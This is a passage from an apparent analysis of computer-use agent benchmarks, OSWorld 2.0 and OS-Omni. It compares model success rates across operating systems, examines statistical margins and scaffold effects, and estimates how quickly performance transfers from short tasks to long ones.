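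If the lower entry comes from the original release, the fairest comparison is between Claude Opus 4.8 at 20.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 31.4%, a gain of 11 points, or about 12 tasks. The other 13 points of the rise would come from the revision and from chance. With 108 tasks, a score of 44% has a margin of error of roughly 9 points from chance alone.

Higher spending doesn't seem to explain the newer model's lead. Simular reports that Claude Opus 5 cost $23.70 per task, about a third of what Claude Opus 4.8 cost in June.

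### The same kind of work on another system

OSWorld and its successor both run on Linux, so neither shows how well agents use a phone or a Mac. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 48 tasks for each of six platforms, plus 12 workflows that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. The agents saw only screenshots, and scripts checked the final state.

The tasks take people an average of 201 seconds, compared with 112 for OSWorld's. Shen and colleagues call them long because people need about 68 steps instead of 15, but they are far shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. The benchmark therefore mainly tests transfer between platforms.

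| | Linux | Web | Android | Windows | macOS | iOS | Desktop and phone | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.6% | 76.9% | 72.6% | 78.4% | 79.8% | 75.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.6% | 87.5% | 77.1% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 58.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.4% | 70.8% | 81.3% | 62.5% | 54.2% | 41.7% | 83.3% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.8% | 81.3% | 66.7% | 58.3% | 39.6% | 18.8% | 50.0% | 59.7% |
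| GLM-5.3 | 68.8% | 45.8% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 16.7% | 24.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 6.3% | 6.3% | 31.3% | 6.3% | 4.2% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 11.7% |

The three strongest agents averaged 90% on Linux but only 31% on iOS, while people did about equally well on every platform. Someone who knew only the agents' Linux scores would have expected them to beat people on all platforms. With 48 tasks per platform, the margin of error is up to about 14 points, far too small to explain a gap of almost 60 points.

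The paper's headline figure, 68.5% for Claude Opus 5.5, is an average over the seven groups, so each of the 12 combined workflows counts four times as much as any other task. When every task counts equally, GPT-6 Astra leads by one task, with 201 successes to Claude's 200. Claude leads 10 to 7 on the combined workflows, but if the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time.

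The uneven scores may partly reflect the test software. On Linux, the software carries out clicks with PyAutoGUI, a standard tool that many earlier tests used, while on iOS it needs a separate testing tool. A slow or awkward connection to the phone would lower an agent's score even if the model understood the screen. Developers may also have trained their models mostly on Linux, where the best-known benchmark runs. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Better test software could fix the first problem, but fixing the second would take more training.

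A benchmark score can carry over poorly even to other tasks on the same operating system. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, according to its developer, but completed only 3 of the 48 Linux tasks in OS-Omni. Since much of the work is similar, the gap suggests a mismatch between the model and the scaffold more than a lack of ability. But anyone who runs the model in an unfamiliar scaffold could have the same problem.

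Some of the failures would be serious in real use. In a simulated bank, an agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a travel application, another agent made the correct number of confirmed bookings, five, but one was a duplicate and one of the required trips was missing. An agent that checked only the total would have missed the mistake.

### Hard benchmarks have fallen before

The best reason to think these low scores may not last is that OSWorld looked just as hard in 2024, yet Simular's agent passed the human score on it in December 2025. Phone benchmarks have followed a similar course. Dong and colleagues say specialised agents have reached a "saturation point" on the simpler tasks in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of Android applications.

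Low scores on a new benchmark also partly reflect the choice of tasks. OSWorld 2.0 deliberately includes problems that earlier benchmarks neglected, such as contradictory records and moving pop-ups. Many jobs that take a person an hour or two are more routine, so the 20.6% score doesn't mean that agents would fail four-fifths of all such jobs.

Results on OSWorld 2.0 so far support the reply. The record on the older benchmark rose from 24.5% to about 45% between late 2024 and mid-2025. The listed record on OSWorld 2.0 rose through a similar range in five months, though the revision contributed to that rise. Even using the lower entry for Claude Opus 5, the full-completion rate rose by half within a few months of the release.

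The higher entry also suggests that progress has reached some of the longer tasks. About 33 of the 108 tasks take a skilled person less than an hour. An agent that scores 44.3% completes about 48 tasks, so at least 15 of them must take longer. The lower entry is much weaker evidence because it represents only 34 completed tasks, nearly all of which could be short. Both inferences assume that the revised release has about the same mix of task lengths.

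Together, the two benchmarks give a rough estimate of how long agents take to score as well on long tasks as they did on short ones. The best agents reached about 20% on OSWorld in autumn 2024 and on OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, about 20 months later. They reached about 45% on the first in mid-2025 and 44% on the second by November 2026, about 17 months later. The newer tasks are 48 times as long, so if the time horizon doubled every four months, the expected delay would be 22 months. For forecasting performance on long computer tasks from short ones, a delay of about a year and a half fits these results better than immediate transfer or no transfer. But the estimate comes from two benchmarks by the same group, both on Linux, and OS-Omni gives no reason to expect the same delay on a phone.
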